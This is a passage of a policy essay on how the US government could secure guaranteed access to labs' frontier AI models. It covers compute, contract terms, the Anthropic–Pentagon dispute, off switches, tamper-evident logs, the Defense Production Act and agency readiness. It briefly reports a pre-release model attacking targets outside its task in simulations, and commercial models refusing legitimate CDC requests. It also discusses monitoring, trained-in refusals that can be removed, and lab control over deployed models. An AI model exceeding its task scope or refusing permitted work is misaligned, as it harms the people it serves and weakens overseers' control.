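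A new company, National Compute, hopes to fill this gap by pooling capacity from many suppliers and letting government agencies, companies and researchers buy it as needed or reserve it for larger projects. Antena 3 reports that the company wants two gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and has so far secured 750 megawatts. Before using the network, an agency would need to know which of the suppliers' sites were secure enough for unreleased weights.

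A prepaid contract should reserve a specific amount of computing capacity at specific times. Computing credits, like those the companies pledged to Genesis, pay for use but don't necessarily guarantee that any machines are available. They suit a scientist who can wait a few days better than an agency whose network is under attack.

**Government-owned centres.** This is the only option in which neither the lab nor a cloud company can ration the government's computing power. But the centres are slow to build, and if sized for a defender's busiest week, they would stand idle for much of the year. A sensible compromise is to own enough capacity to keep searching and monitoring the most important systems, and to use the lab or a cloud company for the rest. In the invented example, a centre that can run 3,000 agents would let the agency complete its 30 searches in 12 weeks without outside help.

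The White House ordered a plan for this kind of computing capacity in NSPM-11. Section 4(b) gave the President's science adviser and budget director 90 days, until 3 September, to draw up a roadmap with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA. The roadmap is meant to give every part of the national security enterprise "adequate access to advanced computing resources". It should include new high-security centres for AI systems that operate at scale, and a range for testing AI in national security work, if Congress provides the money.

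It is unclear whether officials have finished the roadmap, which they could have kept secret because it concerns classified facilities. The memorandum does not define "adequate", so a roadmap could satisfy the order while planning for far less capacity than a lab has.

Section 2(c) of the memorandum may be more useful to an agency that relies on a lab's servers. It sets a policy against letting companies switch off or "degrade" systems that missions depend on. A lab that halved an agency's computing allocation would arguably be degrading the agency's system, so a contract that follows this policy should set a minimum allocation. Neither section covers Congress, which would have to fund its own computing power as well as the executive's.

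## Setting the terms of use

Once an agency has a model and the chips to run it, officials and the lab still have to agree on what the agency may do with the model, which safeguards to remove, who keeps the records, and who can change the model or switch it off. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over some of these terms in public and in two courts.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the Pentagon's terms as of January 2026. These were looser than an ordinary customer's and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the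 decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand to all suppliers. In his AI strategy memo, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days, by 8 July.

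Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each ban. He considered Claude too unreliable to make lethal decisions, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate. For example, American agencies have bought people's location data from brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of such records into a profile of each person. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

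The Pentagon's main reason was that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the country fights. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also had a practical worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. A commander under attack can't wait for a call back. This is a strong objection to granting exceptions by phone, but the two sides could have met it by agreeing on the exceptions in advance.

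Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. That afternoon Trump ordered every agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March under two laws. A day later Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

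Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month and ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, had denied it a fair hearing, and had misused a law about covert sabotage. Michael had at first claimed that Anthropic could shut off Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't reach a copy of the model once the Pentagon has it. The government then dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

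The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September by two votes to one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. The majority held that the law did not require a finding of malice. They also concluded that the designation resulted from the failed negotiations, not from Anthropic's public statements. Every lab trains its own models and supplies the updates, so the government could make the argument about altered updates against any of them.

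On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, no decision is known and the designation remains in force.

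In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Other parts of government still want Anthropic's models. By 1 December the company had opened Mythos 5.2 to approved public-sector cybersecurity teams on Amazon's government cloud (unwire.hk, *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞*, 2026).

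Anthropic's refusal did little to check the state. It kept Claude out of some military work, but the Pentagon had already signed up other suppliers, and Hegseth said those suppliers had never raised such concerns. The refusal was also expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing in November, so it could afford the loss, but a smaller lab might have given in.

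### Section 2(c) and the off switch

In June, while both lawsuits were under way, the White House turned the Pentagon's position on supplier control into general policy. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to block, disable or degrade an AI system that staff depend on for their missions. A company must also be unable to materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The provision could also be read as allowing a company to keep an off switch if the government approves.

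The section concerns what a company is able to do, so a promise never to use an off switch is weaker than having no off switch. Agencies may still rely on "contractual clauses or other means". A copy of Claude Gov, the version for national security work, meets the strict standard once it is on the Pentagon's systems. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" such a copy. It can update the model only by supplying a new one, which the Pentagon tests first. A model on the lab's own servers can't meet the standard, so an agency that starts with one on the first day should not let a mission depend on it until the agency has a copy elsewhere.

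Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. Agency heads can grant written exceptions for up to a year. Section 2(d) forbids unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor free speech, but the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Its protections for citizens are therefore weaker than its protections for the government against suppliers.

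A lab's off switch could protect the public or endanger it, depending on whether the plotters are in the government or the lab. If officials used a model to pick out political opponents for arrest, a lab with an off switch could end that use the same afternoon. But if the people running the lab were planning an attack, they could first switch off the model that guards the army's networks. Section 2(c) prevents this sabotage, but it also removes the lab's quickest way to stop an abusive government.

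A power that takes effect more slowly may be a reasonable compromise. The lab could not interfere with a model an agency already had, but a court could suspend delivery of new models if officials broke the agreed limits. With a four-month doubling time, an agency would be behind by a factor of two after four months without new models and a factor of eight after a year. This would put real pressure on officials who abused a model for months, but would not help a lab insider planning an immediate attack. A court has to make this decision, because the government's access would not be guaranteed if the lab could suspend deliveries on its own authority.

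The compromise does not help against officials who need the model for only one night. Refusals trained into the weights might help, because they work even when nobody outside the agency can reach the model. The lab could train every copy, including its own, to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. But anyone who holds the unencrypted weights can train the refusals out, and the model may also wrongly refuse during a legitimate operation. A lab also has a legal reason to be cautious, because the appeals court counted Claude's past refusals against Anthropic even though the company had since fixed the problem.

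### Purposes and safeguards

An "any lawful use" term is short and lets an agency find uses that nobody thought of when the parties signed. But the executive's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, sometimes in secret, and the law may not yet address what a new model can do. A list of permitted purposes would be safer at first, but the parties would have to amend it whenever an agency found a new use.

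A better clause would allow any lawful use within the agency's own duties, apart from a few bans. The agency could not use a model to build profiles of people in the United States without a court order for each person, to choose human targets without a person's decision, or to work on election campaigns. Drafters would also have to define what each ban covers. A ban on autonomous killing, for example, need not cover the guns that ships already carry to shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

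The right safeguards depend on the team's job. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. Disease specialists may need answers that would be dangerous to give the public, but a tax office does not. The guarantee should remove safeguards for a named team in a named field. A team that looks for software flaws would get full help with hacking but none with pathogens. To keep parity, its model should refuse no more requests than the version lab staff use for the same work.

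The government's security officials should also approve the teams that qualify, and the lab should have a few days to take any objection to an independent reviewer. If the lab vetted the teams under a guarantee, it could turn down any agency it fears. Government teams that want Mythos 5.2 must pass Anthropic's vetting, according to unwire.hk. Vetting is sensible for a product that finds flaws so well. Some members of an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, though Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many the members repaired.

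### Logs, queries and trade secrets

Claude Gov's monitoring software records a risk score for prompts but can't block them, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. This arrangement protects military secrets well, but it gives citizens little protection because an official who misuses the model may also control the evidence.

A standard technique makes it hard to alter such records later. The software that runs the model gives each log entry a fingerprint, which is a short number calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

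fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is a function whose output, the fingerprint, changes completely if a single character of the input changes. Editing or deleting one entry changes every later fingerprint. If the agency sends its latest fingerprint to the congressional office each evening, the office can detect if officials later rewrite that day's entries. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the queries. This method can't detect queries that were never logged, so outsiders would also have to inspect the logging software.

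The logs would cost little to store. At an assumed 2,200 tokens per decision, a month of activity at Anthropic's scale would produce about nine terabytes of text, which fits on one large hard drive. Theft is a greater concern because the logs would reveal unfixed flaws, so they need at least as much protection as the systems they describe.

If the agency is guarding against lab insiders, the lab should not see the agency's queries, because insiders would learn from them which weaknesses remained. But hiding the queries also prevents the lab's staff, who know the model best, from noticing malfunctions. The agency could send them fault reports that describe what the model did wrong and leave out the secret details.

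An agency with early access might learn the lab's secrets, including how it built a model, how the model scored in tests and when the lab plans to release it. A rival would pay well for this information, and so might an investor, now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. American law already bars federal officials from trading on such information, but investigators would need a list of everyone who had it. The agreement should also forbid distillation, which means training another model on this one's answers, since an agency may have contracts with several labs or be building models itself. The confidentiality terms should not cover evidence of crimes, because they would then stop the people best placed to report a plot from doing so.

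### Using a model before its safeguards are finished

An unfinished model may refuse fewer requests and may also go beyond its instructions. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of its task.

Hegseth accepted this kind of risk in his January memo, where he told the military that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model does what people intend. His position is defensible for a model that summarises reports, because a person can ignore a bad summary, but it is a poor rule for agents that hold passwords to live systems. If, to use invented numbers, 3,000 agents each did ten tasks a day and exceeded their permissions in one task out of 1,000, the agency would have 30 incidents a day. Even if its other controls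 stopped 99% of them, one would get through about every three days.

Staged access would remove much of this danger with little loss to defenders. The agency would first run the model on a copy of its software, using machines with no connection to anything else. The model can find many flaws in source code this way, but it would miss those that appear only when real systems interact. It could next read live systems without changing them, and later make changes that a person had approved.

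Labs may impose a delay on themselves. On 30 November Amodei proposed a 14-day wait before a lab uses a new frontier model to build its successor, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) reports that Anthropic has already adopted the wait. An agency could use those two weeks for the first stage. The agency should start on the first day, because the reported wait covers only AI development, so insiders could still use the model for hacking during it.

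### A model set of terms

These terms suit a guarantee that mainly protects against lab insiders and starts with cyber defence. Someone who feared officials more than insiders might allow courts to order the immediate shutdown of a deployed model, and accept the risk that plotters could trigger a shutdown.

| Matter | Term | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Any lawful use within the agency's duties, except profiling people in the US without individual court orders, killing without a human decision, and campaigning | Officials must give up some lawful uses, even in an emergency |
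| Safeguards | Removed for named teams in named fields, down to the level lab staff have for the same work | A corrupt team member has a dangerous tool |
| Logs | The agency records every query and sends daily fingerprints to the congressional office, which can read the full logs | More people can leak a list of unrepaired flaws |
| Lab's view of queries | None once the agency has its own copy; the lab gets fault reports only | The lab can't spot misuse and is slower to fix faults |
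| Trade secrets | No disclosure, share trading or distillation, with an exception for evidence of crimes | The public learns less about models that its government uses |
| Changes | A new version replaces the old one only after the agency has tested and approved it | The agency keeps known faults for longer |
| Stopping | The lab can't stop a deployed copy; a court can suspend new deliveries if officials break the terms | Nobody outside the agency can stop a sudden abuse |
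| Unfinished models | The lab hands over its test results, and the agency moves from an isolated copy to live systems in stages | Flaws that appear only in live systems stay open for longer |

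## Making the guarantee binding

The terms are of little use if the lab can drop them when they become inconvenient. A voluntary agreement, a procurement contract, an executive order or a statute could hold the lab to them. Each is hardest to apply to a lab like Safe Superintelligence, which has released no model and may never want the government as a customer.

| Form | Who can end it | Time to make it | Lab that sells nothing to the government | Unreleased model |
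|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Either side, at any time | Days or weeks | Covered only if it agrees | Covered only if the lab offers it |
| Procurement contract | The government at will; the lab by declining to renew, or by breaking the contract and paying damages | Weeks or months | Not covered | Covered only if the contract is written to include it |
| Executive order | The President or a successor, with a signature; a court | Days to sign, months to carry out | Covered only through a power Congress has already granted | The same |
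| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house; a court | Usually months or years | Covered | Covered, if the definitions include internal use |

A contract is the easiest of these to improve. It could guarantee access to the most capable model that the lab's staff use for their own work, instead of a product on the lab's price list. The remedy would still be weak, because courts usually award money for a breach instead of ordering delivery. An agency that needed the model to repair its network would get the money years too late to help with the repair.

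A statute takes longer, though Congress can move quickly when it has a deadline. In the summer of 2026 the Senate replaced the text of a House bill on African trade with a measure to fund the government. The House took up the new text on 1 September (Congressional Record, 2026), and Trump signed it the next day. But that law mostly continued existing programmes, and a new obligation on some of the country's richest companies would attract far more lobbying.

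If Congress forced labs to hand over their weights, the government would probably have to compensate them, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. A statute also depends on the executive to enforce it. Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement during 2025. If a guarantee gave a congressional office its own copy of each model, a President who disliked the arrangement could decline to pursue a lab that failed to deliver. The statute could let the office sue, but American judges have often refused to hear lawsuits by parts of Congress.

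### Why Executive Order 14409 guarantees nothing

Three provisions of the White House order keep it from binding any lab. Section 3(b) describes what developers "would be able to" do under a voluntary framework, so a lab that does nothing does not violate the order. Section 3(c) prevents officials from reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or "any other person", so an agency that a lab turned away could not sue the lab under the order.

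Section 3(c) is narrower than it may appear, because a duty to share a model with an agency is different from a requirement to get permission before releasing it. The clause also doesn't stop Congress from imposing either one. But officials would still need another source of authority for a duty to share.

Section 2(c) of the order comes closest to providing for operational use. It directs CISA to make it easier for agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". However, it does not require any lab to supply the models.

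The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework would have gaps if major developers declined to take part or if officials defined covered models narrowly. As an example of how easily orders end, it notes that Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

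A tougher order would need authority from Congress or the Constitution, because a President generally can't create new duties for private companies without it. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The America First Policy Institute's proposal that the President require labs to submit their internal models would therefore need a statute.

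### Requests that were hard to refuse

Labs sometimes did what officials wanted in 2026 without any such statute. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026) anticipated part of the reason in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. They found no penalty in the order for staying out of the framework, but warned that a lab that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources, or selection as a trusted partner.

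The limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how this worked. AP reported that Sam Altman spoke with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, two days before the announcement. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had a lot to lose. Commerce's order against Anthropic served as a warning, OpenAI's possible stock market listing made a public quarrel with the government riskier, and Trump had suggested that the government might own part of the leading AI companies.

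OpenAI complied but objected to this process becoming the long-term default, and it called the restricted launch a temporary step towards wider availability in the following weeks. It is unclear from this objection how OpenAI would respond to an agency that wanted to use a model without delaying anyone else's access.

Pressure of this kind is faster than any of the four legal forms, and it can apply to an unreleased model as long as officials know the model exists. But I would not call the result a guarantee. The government's leverage over a lab depends on what the lab wants at the time, and officials can use the same pressure to keep a model from Congress or an ally. Courts may also undo the pressure, as Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic showed.

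### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the existing statute that comes closest to letting the government demand access. Title I lets the President require companies to accept government contracts for materials and services and to perform them ahead of other work when he considers this necessary for national defence. The government pays for what it orders. A person who wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. The fine would be trivial for a frontier lab, but its executives would take the risk of prison seriously.

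The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists two further conditions. The President must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. In the statute itself, these conditions apply to orders that control a material's general distribution, so an order for one agency's use of one model would probably not have to meet them.

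Section 705 of the act also lets officials demand information, including by subpoena. The Biden administration used this power in 2023 to tell companies to report on their largest training runs. An agency could first demand a list of the models that a lab's staff use, then place a priority order for the best one.

The Pentagon threatened to use this act against Anthropic in February 2026, as jhallard recounts. The threat implied that Claude was essential to the country's defence, which is hard to reconcile with labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon never carried out the threat, so no court had to decide whether the act covers language models.

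### Whether a priority order could reach an internal model

The government would begin with a good case. A lab that runs a model for its own staff can clearly run it for an agency, and the act covers services as well as goods. Labs could not easily claim that they never supply weights, because OpenAI took o3 to Los Alamos and the Pentagon has had its own copies of Claude.

The Commerce Department's regulation on priority orders lets a supplier reject an order for an item that it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. An internal-only model fits this description closely, so a lab could invoke this exception. The government could reply that the item is access to frontier models in general, which the lab already sells, and that the newest model is just a better version. The lab would answer that it has never offered this model to anyone. Commerce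 can override the exception by directing a company to accept the order, so the regulation would slow a determined administration but might not stop it.

The regulation also lets a supplier turn down a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have cited this in February if the Pentagon had ordered Claude without the usual restrictions.

The government and the lab would also argue over price. Under a priority order, the buyer normally pays the going rate, but a model that has never been on sale has none. A reasonable starting point would be the price of the lab's best public model, adjusted for the extra computing power the internal model uses.

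An order to change the model would be harder to defend than an order to supply it. In jhallard's imagined escalation, the military demands a version without the trained-in refusals, and the lab replies that nobody can compel it to make a product that doesn't exist. jhallard disclaims legal expertise but notes that the law on this is unclear even for ventilators and masks, which a buyer can at least specify exactly. An unreleased model falls between an existing product and one not yet made, because the model exists but the lab hasn't turned it into a product. A government that accepts it unfinished, with whatever refusals it has, is in a stronger position than one that asks for changes.

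Officials also can't use the act to seize the weights. The original law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

The act is better suited to securing computing power than access to a secret model. Labs and cloud companies sell computing time to many customers, and a priority order could put an agency whose network was under attack ahead of the rest. But all these powers belong to the President, who can delegate them to his departments. A congressional office could not place an order, so a guarantee that relied on the act would strengthen only the executive branch.

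### An act that keeps expiring

Most of the act's powers expire on a date that Congress sets, and its recent extensions have been short. The powers lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended them to 30 January 2026, and an annual defence law moved the date to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) replaces that date with 11 December. The final law, which Trump signed on 2 September, extends various expiring authorities to the same day, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). As of early December 2026, no later extension is known, so the powers to place priority orders and demand information may soon lapse again.

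An earlier lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991 and covered the whole Gulf War. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse, but they can arguably keep placing priority orders under umbrella contracts that already have priority status. An agency that wanted this backing for AI would do well to sign such an umbrella contract while the act was in force.

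Two proposals would extend the act to September 2031. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Representative Palmer (2026) offered in June, would change only the date. H.R. 7688 passed a House committee 41–0 in April but had no companion bill in the Senate by mid-August. It would also limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A President can declare a national emergency on his own, so this limit would probably make priority orders more visible but not much rarer. It would still rule out routine use of the act to get each new model.

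Presidents also use the Defense Production Act without compelling anyone. In June Trump invoked its section on voluntary agreements so that arms makers could discuss munitions shortages with the government and each other, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. That section doesn't expire with the others, and it gives companies some protection from antitrust law. It could help several labs agree on common terms for government access, but each lab would be free to stay out.

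### Aircraft, telephone calls and satellite images

The government already has priority use of private capacity in several industries. Among supporters of AI access, Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement as a precedent, and Sitaraman and Pascal cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Supporters are not known to have cited the three programmes below.

| Programme | Trigger | Payment | Main difference from AI |
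|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Reserve Air Fleet | The military's transport commander activates it with the defense secretary's approval | Agreed rates for each flight, plus a share of peacetime government business | Airlines commit aircraft of known types that they already fly for customers |
| Priority telephone service | An authorised official enters a code when the lines are busy | The government pays carriers for the service; users pay little or nothing | The official gets the same service as the public, only sooner |
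| Satellite imagery | An agency orders images under a standing contract | Fees under contracts that can last ten years | The companies take the images in order to sell them |

Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s, airlines promise aircraft and crews for emergencies. In return, they can compete for steady government business, including military charter flights and the contracts under which federal employees buy tickets. The military has activated the fleet only three times: for the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021, when it called on 18 aircraft.

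A similar bargain could give an agency computing power in an emergency, and perhaps models too. Under it, the government would buy its everyday AI only from labs that promised it their best internal model. But the offer would have to be large, since Anthropic held out against the Pentagon despite the likely cost. A lab with no government sales could ignore the offer.

Telephone priority, which CISA runs, is the best precedent for sharing a busy service. An official's call goes ahead of others waiting for a line. Nobody has to declare an emergency first, so officials don't lose time arguing about whether one exists. An agency could have the same kind of standing priority on a lab's servers, with a limit on how much capacity it can use.

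Steady government purchases can support an industry, as they have in satellite imagery. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, signed agreements of up to ten years with Maxar, Planet and BlackSky. But buyers can abuse their position. In late 2001 the government paid about $2 million a month for exclusive rights to one company's images of Afghanistan, which kept them from journalists and aid groups. A contract for an internal model should bar the government from buying exclusive access, because that would recreate the concentration of power that the guarantee is meant to prevent.

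In all three programmes, the government gets something the company already sells or was built to sell. But a lab may make more by keeping its best model to help build the next one than by selling it, so payment alone may not be enough to guarantee the government access.

### Bills and the labs' own proposals

No bill introduced in 2026 is known to require labs to let agencies use internal-only models. The Congressional Research Service's July analysis names two measures on testing. H.R. 6356, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, then a discussion draft, would set rules for transparency and security testing of frontier models. If a bill of this kind defined deployment to include use by a lab's own staff, the government would at least learn that an internal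 model existed.

OpenAI also wants a federal law. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed the executive order, proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend precautions but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the lab could release the model without penalty. Assessors certified by CAISI would also make periodic checks that covered "highly capable internal deployments" and progress towards AI that improves itself. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

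This would give officials a much better view of internal models than the voluntary framework does, but no right to use them. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to ban any frontier system from government machines until it has gone through a recognised safety evaluation, which could get in the way of guaranteed access. The mandatory evaluation comes before public release, so a model the lab never meant to release might never be evaluated. A law that combined OpenAI's plan with guaranteed access would need an exception for isolated machines, so that an agency could start work on them on the first day, while the evaluation was under way.

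The annual defence authorisation bill is the most plausible vehicle for such a law, because Congress has passed one for 65 years in a row. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists AI among the subjects still to be negotiated in the current bill, which the House passed in July. The Senate has failed to bring its version to the floor, and a guarantee that first appeared in last-minute talks would get little scrutiny, so next year's bill is more realistic. Meanwhile, agencies could require access to internal models in their contracts. This would cover the labs that want government business and give Congress some experience to draw on when it writes rules for the others.

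## Preparing agencies to use the models

Even if a law required a lab to give CISA its best model on the first day, CISA might not repair anything with it for months. How soon CISA gets results depends on its absorptive capacity, which *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends.

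To make use of a model, an agency has to recognise what the model can do, fit it to the agency's work and act on the results. An agency can fail at any of these. Its staff may not realise that the model can find flaws in a program without the source code. They may know this but have no way to give the model the program. Or they may get a list of flaws that nobody has the authority to fix.

Cohen and Levinthal argued that an organisation's ability to use outside knowledge, which they called absorptive capacity, depends mostly on what it already knows, so a firm that does some research itself is better at using other people's. They doubted that a firm without this ability could quickly gain it by hiring consultants, because part of it is knowledge of the firm's own needs and procedures. An agency that wants to use an internal-only model on the day it gets access should therefore practise on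 public models first.

### From delivery to a repaired flaw

If CISA wanted to use a new model to repair civilian agencies' software, a guarantee would at least mean it didn't have to buy the model. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs say contracts under the ordinary federal rules can take two years to award.

An official first has to authorise the system, which took a long time for ChatGPT at the Pentagon. The department announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join its GenAI.mil platform (MeriTalk, 2026), and staff could first use it there 203 days later, on 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing, though contracts and engineering may have taken some of the 203 days.

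Hegseth's January memo offered two remedies, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Offices are to accept one another's security authorisations more quickly, and a Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. But the board meets monthly, so a request that just misses a meeting could wait about 30 days, and the Pentagon wants to have new models within that time. Waiving a requirement also removes any protection it gave.

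CISA next has to connect the model to data, including source code and network records that other agencies hold. The Pentagon's AI office is working with 800 data sources, and the Pentagon's logistics agency still has inconsistent practices that make information hard to share, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026).

Combining data can also produce new secrets. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gave the example of a model that could use maintenance, supply and deployment records to work out which military units were least ready, even though no single document contained that assessment. A model that read every agency's network records could produce a guide to attacking those networks, so CISA should decide beforehand where staff may store the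 results.

CISA also needs the right to share its findings. GAO found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency couldn't share a damage-assessment model's output with some federal and state partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract. A guarantee should let CISA send its findings to any software maker or hospital that needs them.

Staff then have to learn to use the model, and a sudden launch can confuse them. When GenAI.mil went live in December 2025, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on people's screens, and at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers were behind it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*).

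CISA's procedures have to change too. If the model finds flaws every day, a team that installs patches once a month will fall behind. Someone also needs standing permission to take a server offline. Andrew Mapes, the deputy head of the Pentagon's AI office, wants tools that fit into existing workflows because users' jobs are "already hard enough". Such tools will attract more users, but they won't help much if the existing workflow is what slows the work down.

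Finally, people have to check the findings, repair the real flaws and watch for the model's mistakes. GAO surveyed ten officials involved in Pentagon AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

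CISA could do most of this work before the model arrives. The numbers of days here are invented:

| Step | Days if CISA starts at delivery | Days if CISA has prepared | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | 60 | 5 | Approve the machines and software in advance, then test only the new model |
| Data | 30 | 2 | Connect the data to an older model |
| Training | 20 | 3 | Practise on public models |
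| Procedures | 30 | 0 | Agree on who can order a repair |
| First checks and repairs | 10 | 5 | Have reviewers on call |
| Total | 150 | 15 | |

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the lab's newest model could handle tasks 2.4 times as long as CISA's model could by the time an unprepared CISA made its first repairs. If CISA had prepared, the tasks would be 1.1 times as long. Agencies don't need the lab's cooperation for any of this preparation, so they could begin before Congress passes any guarantee.

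### Whether the Pentagon meets its 30-day target

Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top secret cloud, which is not connected to the internet. It does not give a start date, so the figure may not be strictly comparable with the Pentagon's target of 30 days from public release. If Microsoft began before GPT-4's release in March 2023, the delay after release was shorter than 18 months.

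The best-documented delivery under the new target took eight weeks, almost four weeks longer than the target allowed. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that Google's commercial customers got Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and GenAI.mil's users got the full version in late April. But staff had already used a preview for several weeks, so the Pentagon may have met the target on a generous reading that counts the preview.

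Google says it can get security approval faster than its competitors because its government customers use its commercial cloud instead of physically separate data centres. This approach doesn't work for a top secret network that has to stay off the internet, like the one that runs o3 at Los Alamos.

ChatGPT was a version behind when it launched at the Pentagon. Staff got GPT-5.4, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work said GPT-5.6 would follow "soon", according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

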